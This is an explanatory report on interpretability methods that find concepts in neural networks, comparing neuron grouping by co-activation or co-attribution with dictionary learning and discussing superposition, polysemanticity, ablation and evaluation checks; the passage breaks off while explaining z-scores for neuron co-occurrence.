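# Grouping neurons by co-activation versus dictionary learning for finding the concepts a neural network uses

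## Neurons, concepts and the ways they can be mixed

A neural network computes its output in many small steps, using numbers called weights that training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Nobody specifies what the intermediate steps should compute. An image classifier that tells a beagle from a car presumably computes something about fur and wheels, but its weights are not labeled, so finding the concepts it uses requires examining its internals. Two families of methods do this without fixing a list of concepts in advance. Neuron grouping clusters the network's own neurons that are active, or influential, on the same inputs. Dictionary learning trains a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, to express the network's internal state as a sum of a few learned directions. Which method suits a given network depends largely on how its concepts correspond to its neurons.

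### Neurons, activations and directions

A network consists of layers of neurons. On a given input, each neuron outputs one number, its activation. In an image model the usual unit is a channel, a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the picture. Transformer language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They alternate between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. A neuron in such a model is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP block. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) specify that its activation is the number that comes out of the nonlinearity, a simple function whose graph is not a straight line. The best-known nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero.

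A layer's activations form a list of numbers, one per neuron, which marks a point in a space where each neuron is an axis. A direction in this space is any weighted combination of neurons, such as neuron 12 plus half of neuron 40. A single neuron is the simplest kind of direction.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) fed generated pictures to a vision network and subtracted its activations for a ball from its activations for a pink ball. The difference behaved like a direction for "pink". Adding it to the activations for an elephant gave roughly the activations for a pink elephant. They offer this as one local example, and it may not hold for every concept.

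Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found a single neuron that is active almost only on French text in one of the Pythia models, a family of open language models. Even in this clear case the match is imperfect, since the neuron also fires on French names in English text.

Even if any direction could carry a concept, single neurons may still be meaningful. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the neuron axes differ from all other directions because the network applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, and that this makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons, though it doesn't guarantee it. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an illustrated study of an image classifier, provides some early evidence for this. Random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

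Researchers use "feature" in several senses. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and tentatively adopted one, while Gurnee and colleagues mean a property of the input that most people would recognise. In this report, a concept is a property of inputs or outputs that a person can name and that the network may represent. A feature is a unit, usually a direction, that some method proposes, correctly or not, as the representation of one concept.

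### Finding concepts nobody has named

The task is to produce units that each carry one concept and to identify which of them the network uses, given a trained network and many unlabelled inputs but no list of concepts.

Probing is an older technique for an easier problem, detecting a concept the researcher has already chosen. The researcher labels examples that have the concept and examples that lack it, then trains a simple classifier (the probe) to predict the label from the activations. Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than a hundred properties, restricting each probe to a handful of neurons to see where the information is located. A probe may learn a different concept from the intended one if the examples are poorly chosen. If a dataset for "is a politician" contains only politicians and random words, the probe cannot separate that concept from "is a person". If it contains only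 people, the probe may have found "is political", which would also fire on the name of a party. Probing also cannot find concepts that nobody thought to test.

Nor does a good probe show that the network does anything with the information. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about a feature on six levels, and the gap between "represented" and "used" runs through the middle of their scale:

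1. Some decoder predicts the concept better with the activations than without them.
2. A decoder of a stated type reads the concept back to a stated accuracy.
3. The method has found the concept's actual direction.
4. Replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour.
5. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. The account predicts the results of interventions to which nobody fitted it.

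Success at one level does not guarantee success at the others. A probe gives evidence near the bottom of the scale, so it does not by itself show that a network uses a concept, which is a claim near the top.

### Redundancy and polysemanticity

Neurons in real networks don't match concepts one to one, so finding the concepts takes more than labelling each neuron. *NeurFlow* (2025), a method for grouping neurons in image models, starts from the observation that one neuron can encode several visual features and several neurons can capture the same one.

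Redundancy means that several neurons represent the same concept. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes an image model in which different neurons detect the faces of different dog breeds. Someone labelling neurons one by one would list "dog face" many times and might never notice that these neurons belong together.

A polysemantic neuron is active for several seemingly unrelated concepts. The standard example is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier. It first appeared in *Feature Visualization* as a neuron for cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the possibility that it detects some subtle visual property shared by cats and cars, because images optimised to excite the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts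 as separate things. Polysemantic neurons make computations harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

Redundancy and polysemanticity can occur together. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that fire on the phrase "social security" and mostly don't fire when only one of its two words appears. Each neuron also fires on plenty of unrelated text, sometimes more strongly than on the phrase. But the sum of the three activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed, because each neuron fires on different unrelated text.

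The label "polysemantic" also depends on what counts as one concept, as Tigges and colleagues stress. For example, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in the instruction-tuned version of Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix two concepts if judged by its inputs, which concern unrelated subjects, but not if judged by its output, which is the same in both cases.

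### Superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This would explain the polysemanticity observed in neurons. Olah and colleagues introduced the term for a case in InceptionV1 where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer seems to spread the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Their explanation was that this saves the network a neuron, and that later layers can still tell the two signals apart as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture.

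For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three concepts using directions 120 degrees apart. The inner product of the activation with a concept's direction, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, gives a reading of that concept's strength. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two wrong readings are called interference, and they occur because the directions are not perpendicular. A ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct values 1, 0, 0. But if all three concepts are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no concepts are present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Superposition therefore helps only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once.

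Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions. They cautioned that it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the assumed regime by relative size: far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

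If a layer holds more concepts than neurons, it can't give each concept its own neuron, so some neurons must be mixed. But mixed neurons don't prove that a layer holds more concepts than neurons, although people often infer this. For example, two neurons can represent one concept along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons change when either concept changes, so both look polysemantic. Yet the two directions are at right angles, so each concept can be read off without interference, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each axis one concept. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that a definition of superposition should refer to the directions of the features and not to neurons. Their definition requires that every feature in the set overlap with at least one other and that a single decoder recover all of them to a stated accuracy.

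*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reaches the same conclusion from experiments, citing 2024 work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons. It also warns that dictionaries can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Finding interpretable features with a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the layer was in superposition.

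People disagree about how mixed real neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now says that he and his co-authors misread the InceptionV1 evidence. inneratom-ai (2026) disputes his broader conclusion for language models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*.

### Ablation and KL divergence

Ablation tests whether a network uses a unit by setting the chosen neurons to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and running the network again. When Gurnee and colleagues set the French neuron to zero in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, prediction error rose by 8% on average on French text and barely rose on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, removing one such neuron raised the error on French by only 0.2%.

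For a language model the output is a probability for every possible next token, so the experimenter needs a way to compare two sets of probabilities. The usual choice is the KL divergence. For each token, take the original probability and multiply it by the logarithm of the original probability divided by the new one, then add up the results. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, to which the intact model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose an ablation shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms the KL divergence is

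0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23.

The result would be zero if the ablation had changed nothing, and about 1.76 if it had swapped the two probabilities. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. In the first case, where the result was 0.23, measuring from the changed distribution back to the original gives 0.31.

Redundancy among neurons can make ablation misleading. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that together promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They zeroed all other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and then removed every combination of the six. With all six in place, the average KL divergence from the intact model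 was 0.06. Removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. Someone who tested these neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them matters, which is a good reason to test groups.

### What to ask of a result

Any method will return units of some kind, so the harder task is checking them. One check is whether people can understand the units, which Park and colleagues tested for their neuron groups in a large evaluation with human judges. But a person who sees only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly can badly misjudge what it responds to. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". In a search through ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a reader of that list would have called it a neuron for a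 German word fragment.

Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A score therefore means little until someone has run the same test on random or shuffled units to see whether the result beats chance.

Proposed units can also be judged on faithfulness, which means that the model still makes the same predictions when the experimenter keeps only those units and ablates the rest. A low KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones is one sign of faithfulness. However, a substitute can still give the right outputs through a different computation from the one the network uses.

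The method may work for only a handful of good examples. To measure its coverage, Shilov and colleagues tested their neuron groups, each of at most 128 neurons, on prompts they had not used to find the groups. On 10.3% of these prompts, some group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer to the prediction, compared with 3% for random groups. The remaining prompts may involve computations that no small group of neurons performs, or groups that the search missed, and the coverage figure does not distinguish between these possibilities.

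## Grouping neurons that respond to the same images

The simplest way to group neurons is by co-activation, where two neurons are strongly active on the same inputs. NeuroCartography, which Park and colleagues built for InceptionV1, does this with ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It clusters neurons that seem to represent the same concept, and places neurons for related concepts close together on a map. A person then names each cluster by looking at the image patches that activate its neurons most strongly.

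### Comparing top images

In an image model, each neuron produces an activation map, a grid with one activation for each position in the picture. NeuroCartography runs the network on every photograph, records the highest value in each neuron's map, and keeps the 200 photographs with the highest values as that neuron's top images.

It then compares neurons in the same layer by the Jaccard similarity of their lists, which is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists have a similarity of 1. Two lists of 200 with 36 images in common contain 364 different images between them, so their similarity is 36/364, or about 0.1.

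Comparing every pair of neurons would be slow, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. Park and colleagues use two standard shortcuts. The first, min-hashing, puts all the images in a random order and records which of each neuron's top images comes first. Two neurons get the same record exactly when the first image from their combined list in this order is on both lists. Every image in the combined list is equally likely to come first, so the probability of a match equals the Jaccard similarity, s.

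The second shortcut, locality-sensitive hashing, repeats this with many random orders and divides the records into b bands of r records each. Two neurons land in the same bucket for a band if all r records match, which has probability s^r. They miss each other in every band with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability that they meet at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

The first pass uses r = 3 and b = 2,000. At s = 0.1, the probability of a match is 0.001 in any single band and about 0.86 in at least one of the 2,000 bands.

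| Shared images (of 200) | Jaccard similarity | Probability of meeting in the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 36 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.997 |

The first pass usually groups neurons that share less than a fifth of their top images. This is lenient, but the overlap is still far above chance, because two random lists of 200 from 1.2 million images would share about 0.03 images on average. The pass rejects unrelated neurons and admits nearly all others, including neurons for different things that tend to appear in the same photograph. For example, a neuron for cars and a neuron for roads can easily share 50 top images.

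### Comparing activation maps

The second pass separates such neurons by checking where in the image each one is active. For every group from the first pass, it samples up to 100 of the members' top images. On each image, it marks the positions where each neuron's activation is above zero and computes the Jaccard similarity between different neurons' marked positions.

Suppose a car neuron is active at 40 positions and a road neuron at 60, with 10 in common. Their similarity is 10/90, or 0.11. Two dog-face neurons that are each active at 40 positions, with 38 in common, have a similarity of 38/42, or about 0.9. This pass uses fewer, longer bands (r = 15, b = 20), so the probability that two neurons meet rises steeply with their similarity. It is about 0.09 at a similarity of 0.7, 0.51 at 0.8 and 0.99 at 0.9. For the car and road neurons it is practically zero.

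These figures apply to one image, but the method groups two neurons if they are matched on any of the sampled images, so the second pass is more lenient than it looks. If two neurons had an overlap of 0.6 on each of 100 images, and the chances were independent, they would be grouped about 61% of the time. With an overlap of 0.7, they would almost always be grouped. A single photograph in which a car and the road beneath it activate nearly the same positions could also be enough to group a neuron for cars with one for roads.

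Curve detectors are neurons in the earlier layers of InceptionV1 that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. Park and colleagues found that the first pass grouped them together and the second pass separated them, because detectors for different orientations are active in different places. Someone looking for the concept "curve of this orientation" needs that separation, but someone looking for "curve" would do better with the first-pass groups.

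Running the whole procedure for all 1,000 classes took less than 24 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. Computing the activation maps took most of that time, at about five hours per pass. Every other step took less than an hour.

### Mapping related concepts

The second pass should put neurons for a dog's face and neurons for a dog's tail in separate clusters, but a list of clusters doesn't record that the two concepts are related. NeuroCartography therefore also computes an embedding, which assigns each neuron in the network a vector so that neurons for related concepts get similar vectors.

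The training data are pairs of co-active neurons. For each photograph, the program lists the neurons that have it among their top 200 images, shuffles the list and pairs neighbouring entries. Neurons that share many top images tend to be paired often. The number of pairs grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, but the method can still pick up indirect relations. If neuron A is often paired with B, and B with C, then A and C also end up near each other.

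For each pair of neurons i and j with vectors V_i and V_j, training lowers the cost

−log σ(V_i · V_j) + Σ_m [−log(1 − σ(V_i · V_m)) − log(1 − σ(V_j · V_m))],

where the dot is the inner product and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the inner product of a co-active pair is 2, the first term is about 0.13. If it is −2, the term is about 2.13, so training pulls the two vectors into a similar direction. The sum runs over ten neurons m that the program draws at random from the same layer, and it pushes their vectors away from those of the pair. Without this second part, which goes by the name of negative sampling, the cost could fall towards zero simply by giving every neuron the same long vector. Some of the random neurons will in fact be related to the pair, which adds noise.

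Finally, UMAP, a technique for drawing many-dimensional data on a flat surface, turns the vectors into a map.

The embedding maps neurons from all layers together and places two near each other if they respond to the same images, even if they are active in different parts of those images. Clustering works within one layer and also checks positions. Clusters are therefore meant to group neurons that detect the same concept, while the map places neurons for related concepts near each other. A neuron for dog faces should lie near one for furry bodies on the map, so closeness there is not evidence that two neurons detect the same thing.

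In a follow-up, *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) used nearly the same embedding to compare networks at different stages of training. They note that a polysemantic neuron lands between the groups of neurons it is co-active with. A neuron halfway between the dog and car groups might therefore respond to both dogs and cars, or to something that often appears with both.

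### Can people recognise the groups?

To test the clusters, Park and colleagues showed people image patches for sets of six neurons. In most sets, five neurons came from one cluster and the sixth was an intruder from elsewhere in the network. In the others, all six were random. Participants selected the neurons that seemed to belong together, if any, and gave the group a short name. They knew that some sets were entirely random, but not how many intruders the other sets contained. Of the 99 sets, 43% came from NeuroCartography, 43% from groups the researchers had picked by hand, and 14% from random draws. The participants, 244 workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, made 3,374 judgements.

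A false positive here means including a neuron that doesn't belong. The false positive rate was 30.6% for the random sets, 11.8% for NeuroCartography's clusters and 6.1% for the hand-picked groups. The high rate for the random sets shows how readily people see a pattern in unrelated pictures. The rate for NeuroCartography's clusters was much lower, but still almost twice that of the hand-picked groups.

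The researchers also scored each neuron by the share of participants who included it in the group, and calculated the AUC, the probability that a true member of a group scores higher than an intruder. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.91 for the automatic clusters and 0.97 for the hand-picked ones, each with a margin of 0.04. This calculation used only the answers in which the participant had found a group, so participants who took a cluster for random noise would not lower the AUC.

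Participants also gave similar names to the same cluster. The similarity in meaning between names averaged 0.51 for the same automatic cluster, 0.59 for the same hand-picked group, and 0.30 for different groups.

The test was probably easier than it could have been, because the intruder could come from anywhere in the network. It might be a detector for simple edges, which stands out among neurons that respond to dog faces. A road neuron among car neurons would be harder to spot, and co-activation is most likely to produce mistakes of this kind. In the follow-up, Park, Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on groups they formed from the embedding. With 260 participants, the AUC was 0.90 for groups within one model and 0.86 for groups that mixed models and stages of training.

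Judgements about image patches can't show whether the network uses a group. NeuroCartography's "concept cascade" function comes closer to testing this. The user selects a cluster, the program sets its activation maps to 1 at every position without any input image, and the later layers compute their response. When Park and colleagues did this with a dog-face cluster in layer mixed4c, it activated later clusters that matter for Maltese dogs, beagles and Appenzellers. This intervention is artificial because no real photograph has a dog's face everywhere and nothing else. Park and colleagues suggest removing neurons and tracking the change in accuracy as a future test.

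### The watermark neurons

On the map of InceptionV1, a few neurons lay very far from all the others. Park and colleagues looked at the image patches for these neurons and found that they respond to watermarks, the text that photographers and agencies print over their pictures. A researcher writing a list of visual concepts might not have thought of watermarks. The neurons most closely related to one watermark neuron in layer mixed5b were other watermark neurons in mixed5b, mixed4e and mixed4c, and the clustering had independently grouped four of the mixed5b neurons.

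Park and colleagues explain the isolation by saying that a watermark can appear on a picture of almost anything, so watermark neurons would be co-active with each other but seldom with neurons for any particular content. Other studies suggest that this is only partly right. *B-cos Networks* (2022), which presents more interpretable image classifiers, describes a watermark neuron whose 500 top images came from only a fraction of the classes. In *Mark My Words* (2023), Bykov, Müller and Höhne added random characters to 998 ImageNet pictures and measured how well each output of 20 classifiers separated the marked pictures from the originals. In GoogLeNet, which has the same architecture as InceptionV1, up to 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to Chinese characters. Across the networks, the affected classes included "carton", "monitor", "broom" and "apron", which have little to do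 with text.

Watermarks in this dataset therefore carry information about the class, and classifiers use it. A group of neurons can be isolated on a co-activation map and still affect many predictions.

Distance on the map is also weaker evidence than it appears. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) warns against reading distances between clusters in UMAP plots as distances in the original space, so any outlying group should be checked in the original vectors. The evidence for watermark neurons doesn't come only from the plot, though. *DORA* (2022), which searches for outlying neurons with a different method, found apparent watermark detectors in other ImageNet classifiers and tested them by inserting watermarks into normal images.

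### A neuron with two concepts

NeuroCartography cannot split a polysemantic neuron such as InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

Suppose half of a mixed neuron's 200 top images show cats and half show cars. If it shares 100 images with a pure cat neuron, their Jaccard similarity is 100/300, and the first pass is practically certain to group them. The same holds for a pure car neuron. The second pass doesn't resolve the conflict, because it requires close overlap on only one image, and the mixed neuron may overlap closely with the cat neuron on a cat picture and with the car neuron on a car picture. If the program builds clusters by linking such pairs, the cat and car neurons can end up in one cluster even though they have no top images in common. If cat images fill the mixed neuron's whole list, it looks like a pure cat neuron and its response to cars is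 missed. *NeurFlow* instead sorts each neuron's top examples into semantic groups before it clusters neurons.

### Drawing a graph of co-active neurons

In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) start from average activations rather than top images. They wanted pictures of network activity that resemble the maps of brain activity doctors make with electrodes. They average each neuron's activation within each class of inputs, then subtract its average over all classes. For a network that recognises the ten handwritten digits, this gives each neuron a profile of ten numbers. They compare profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two profiles have the same shape and −1 if they are opposites.

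Each neuron is a node in the graph, and links join the most similar 7.5% of pairs. A layer of 128 neurons has 8,128 pairs, so it gets about 610 links. If some neurons are disconnected from the main part of the graph, the program links them to it through the most similar pair available. A layout algorithm then places linked neurons close together.

Unlike NeuroCartography, this method counts two neurons as similar if they are unusually quiet on the same classes, not only if they are unusually active on the same ones. The profile also contains nothing finer than a class. A neuron that responds to closed loops would have high values for 0, 6, 8 and 9, and so would a neuron that responds to some other property of those digits.

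Krug and colleagues compared eleven ways of laying out the neurons and found the graph layout mediocre. UMAP followed by a step that spreads the neurons out evenly worked best overall. But they judged how the layouts looked, based on whether similar colours were next to each other and formed a few large regions. A layout can do well on these measures even if no region corresponds to a single concept.

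Krug and colleagues also tested whether the maps can reveal a known fault. They changed 90% of the labels for "0" in the training data to "1", then compared the network's activity for zeros it classified correctly with its activity for zeros it got "wrong". The two maps were very similar, which suggested that the labels were the problem. This diagnosis is useful, but it comes from comparing groups of images and doesn't show what each group of neurons represents. They accept that a person still has to find out what the regions do.

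Other researchers build the graph differently. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) weights each link by the number of inputs on which both neurons exceed their own average for the class. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) weights links by the correlation between two neurons' activations, and finds groups with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for sets of nodes with unusually strong links among themselves. Weighted links avoid an all-or-nothing cut-off, but the result still depends on the inputs used to measure the correlation.

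### Factorising images and neurons together

Clusters and graph communities usually give each neuron one place. Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead let a neuron take part in several groups to different degrees. They put a layer's activations in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each image, and approximate it as the product of two smaller tables:

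A ≈ O × F.

Each column of O gives every neuron's weight in one factor, and the corresponding row of F gives that factor's strength in each image. All entries must be zero or positive, so factors can add to each other but can't cancel out. For instance, a neuron might have a weight of 0.8 for a tree factor and 0.5 for a truck factor. Its predicted activation is then 0.8 on an image with tree strength 1 and truck strength 0, and 1.0 on an image with tree strength 0 and truck strength 2. This gives a natural description of a polysemantic neuron, which NeuroCartography lacks.

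Saini and Papalexakis also factorise the images' pixels as D ≈ P × F, using the same table F. They adjust all the tables together to reduce the total squared error, so each factor links a set of images with a set of neurons and a pattern of pixels.

Saini and Papalexakis applied this to ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on the small pictures of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 broader categories. Many of the 20 factors they list are easy to name. One is strongest for beds, televisions and wardrobes, and another for sharks, dolphins and whales. Others are not easy to name, such as one that is strongest for telephones, cockroaches and cups, and another for motorcycles, bicycles and tigers. Two separate factors both consist of willows, maples, pines and oaks. Saini and Papalexakis label each factor with its strongest broad category, so they label the factor for telephones, cockroaches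 and cups "household electrical devices", which leaves out the cockroaches.

Mixed factors and duplicates are typical signs that the number of factors is wrong or that the computation has settled on a poor solution. Too few factors force unrelated concepts into the same factor, while too many split a single concept in two. Both faults appear here, so changing the number alone might not fix them. Repeating the factorisation from different starting values and keeping the factors that recur across runs would help.

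Another problem is that the pixel table contributes to the error, so two images may share a factor because they have similar colours in similar places, even if the network treats them differently. The pixel pattern for the factor covering mountains, castles and bridges is blue at the top, green in the middle and red towards the bottom, which is closer to the average layout of a landscape photograph than to any of these objects.

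A later variant leaves out the pixels and uses only the network's activations. Saini and Papalexakis applied it to a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include no trees, and showed the network pictures from CIFAR-100. One factor still grouped willows, maples, oaks and palms, and another grouped whales, rockets, dolphins and the sea. An untrained network also gives similar activations to similar-looking pictures, so running the same analysis on one would show how much of the grouping is due to training.

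### How the settings shape the groups

**The number of top images.** NeuroCartography's 200 images are about one in 6,000 of the dataset, and a neuron may respond quite differently to the rest. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method for describing neurons in words, gave descriptions that matched the top 0.1% of images well but were often only slightly related to images from the top 1% and 5%. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. One neuron's labels went from windmill to closet to amusement park. Two neurons can therefore share a cluster because of their strongest activations but otherwise have little in common.

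A list of top images can be too long or too short. Park and colleagues point out that if each list held a million images, most neurons would have nearly the same list. If the lists are short, two neurons that both respond to dogs may share no top images because one responds slightly more to beagles and the other to poodles. Park, Lee and colleagues had this problem when comparing different models. The lists seldom overlapped because there were so many images available, so they used a random tenth of ImageNet and kept ten images per neuron. No single length suits every neuron. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) plots each neuron's activations in descending order and finds that some neurons respond to almost every image and others to only a few. It keeps the images whose activation is above a set fraction of the neuron's highest activation, up to a maximum number.

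The simplest check is to repeat the grouping with lists of several lengths and see which neurons stay in the same group. Looking at images further down the ranking also helps.

Some neurons may not belong in any group. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) found neurons whose top images share no consistent pattern. They screen for these by dividing a neuron's 99th-percentile activation by its median, because a low ratio means the neuron's strongest responses are only slightly stronger than its typical ones. Without such a screen, a clustering method will still use these neurons' top images.

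NeuroCartography treats any activation above zero as high when it compares maps. But weak activations may carry little information about a concept. In the ResNet-18 layer that La Rosa and colleagues studied, the lowest of the five activation ranges had an unspecific label, such as "black or blue or grey", for 93% of the neurons they sampled. They got the same kind of label from untrained networks. With a threshold of zero, two neurons that are weakly active across most of a picture would overlap almost completely, even if their strong activations represent different concepts. Checking whether the pair still overlaps at a higher threshold would reveal this.

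A percentage threshold such as the 7.5% rule has a different weakness, because it draws the same number of links however little the neurons have in common. The extra links that keep the graph connected can also attach a neuron to others it barely resembles. The graph looks just as orderly when the neurons have nothing in common. To detect this problem, one can shuffle each neuron's profile and draw the graph again. If the shuffled pairs above the cut-off are about as similar as the real ones, the links are weak evidence that the neurons respond to the same images.

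Park and colleagues chose their band lengths partly by whether the example patches in each cluster looked coherent. This is sensible, but their human test measured much the same thing, so its results are weaker evidence of how well the method would work on a new network with the same settings.

Because NeuroCartography clusters neurons within a layer, a concept present in several layers appears as several clusters. The watermark neurons are an example, and only the map connected them. Saini and Papalexakis compared three layers of ResNet-18 and found that different factors shared more neurons in the earlier layers. Hard clusters in an early layer are therefore less likely to match individual concepts.

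A different problem in the last layers is low spatial resolution. InceptionV1's final activation maps are only seven positions wide and seven high, so a car and the road beneath it can occupy many of the same positions, which gives the second pass less information for separating them. If that pass leaves nearly all the first-pass groups in a late layer intact, the maps may be too coarse for it to divide them.

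Two neurons can be active on the same images because the network treats the things they respond to as one concept, or because those things often appear in the same photographs. Park, Lee and colleagues report that more than 70% of ImageNet's bow tie images show a person wearing one, so a neuron for necks will be active on many of the same images as a neuron for bow ties.

Using a different dataset can completely change the concept a neuron seems to represent. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of one scene classifier twice, using two collections of annotated images. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. The researchers suspect that the collections differ too much in content. For example, dogs appear in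 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. They studied labels, not clusters, but lists of top images also depend on which images are available. They recommend using data similar to the network's training data. That makes the groups more relevant to how the network is normally used, but it also preserves coincidences such as the bow ties and the necks.

An image generator can produce pictures of a concept without its usual surroundings. Ji and colleagues used one to test two labels for a ResNet-18 neuron, one about small round whiskers and one about a curly, dense coat. Both labels were based on the images that activated the neuron most. The neuron's activation rate was 0.26 on pictures generated from the whiskers label and 0.98 on pictures generated from the coat label. The same test would work for a group of neurons. If generated pictures of empty roads activate only some of the neurons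 in a "car" cluster, the cluster contains two concepts.

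## Grouping neurons that drive the same predictions

Neurons can be active on the same inputs without affecting the output. A language model might have twenty neurons that respond to chemistry texts, but if the next word is obviously "of", those neurons probably have little effect on the prediction. An alternative is to group neurons by co-attribution, which puts two neurons together when both have a large estimated influence on the same predictions. Shilov and colleagues do this in a method called neuron community discovery, which they ran on Llama-3.1-8B.

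Other researchers had already traced the neurons behind behaviours they picked in advance. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, did this for subject-verb agreement. Neuron community discovery searches ten million prompts for neurons that are repeatedly influential together, without picking a behaviour first. Researchers ask what each group does only after finding it. Half of the prompts come from educational web pages, a quarter from English Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages.

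### Estimating influence

The method looks only at the last position of each prompt, where the model predicts the next token. It takes the token the model considers most likely, ŷ, and gives each MLP neuron the score

|h × ∂ log p(ŷ)/∂h|,

where h is the neuron's activation. The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the log-probability of ŷ changes as the activation changes. Setting the neuron to zero would change its activation by −h, so the product estimates how much the log-probability would change if someone ablated the neuron.

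Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has an activation of 0.8 and a gradient of 0.5. Multiplying activation by gradient gives them scores of 0.05 and 0.4. The second neuron is eight times as influential, although ranking by activation would put the first one higher.

Ablating every neuron would take a separate run for each of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, but one forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all of them. The gradient-based estimate is cruder than ablation because it assumes that the log-probability changes at a constant rate as the neuron's activation falls to zero. Because the estimate's absolute value is used, neurons that make the prediction less likely can also score as highly as those that make it more likely.

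Shilov and colleagues checked their scores against 28 neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had linked to addition. On addition prompts, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer included 17 of the 28. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 known neurons. Forty neurons chosen at random from the layer's 14,336 would usually include none of the known ones.

For each prompt, the method keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer. It does this even in layers that hardly affect the prediction, so some of the neurons it keeps are unimportant for that prompt.

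### Correcting for popular neurons

The next step is to build a graph with a node for each neuron. For every pair of neurons, the program counts the prompts on which both are in the top five. Two neurons that are each influential on a large share of prompts will often coincide by chance, so the method converts the count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value.

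Shilov and colleagues don't print the formula for the expected value. The simplest null model treats the two neurons as independent, so that each appears in the top five at its own overall rate regardless of the other. If neurons A and B appear on n_A and n_B of N prompts, the expected number of shared prompts is E = n_A × n_B / N. For neurons that appear on a small share of prompts, the standard deviation is about √E, so

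z ≈ (observed count − E) / √E.

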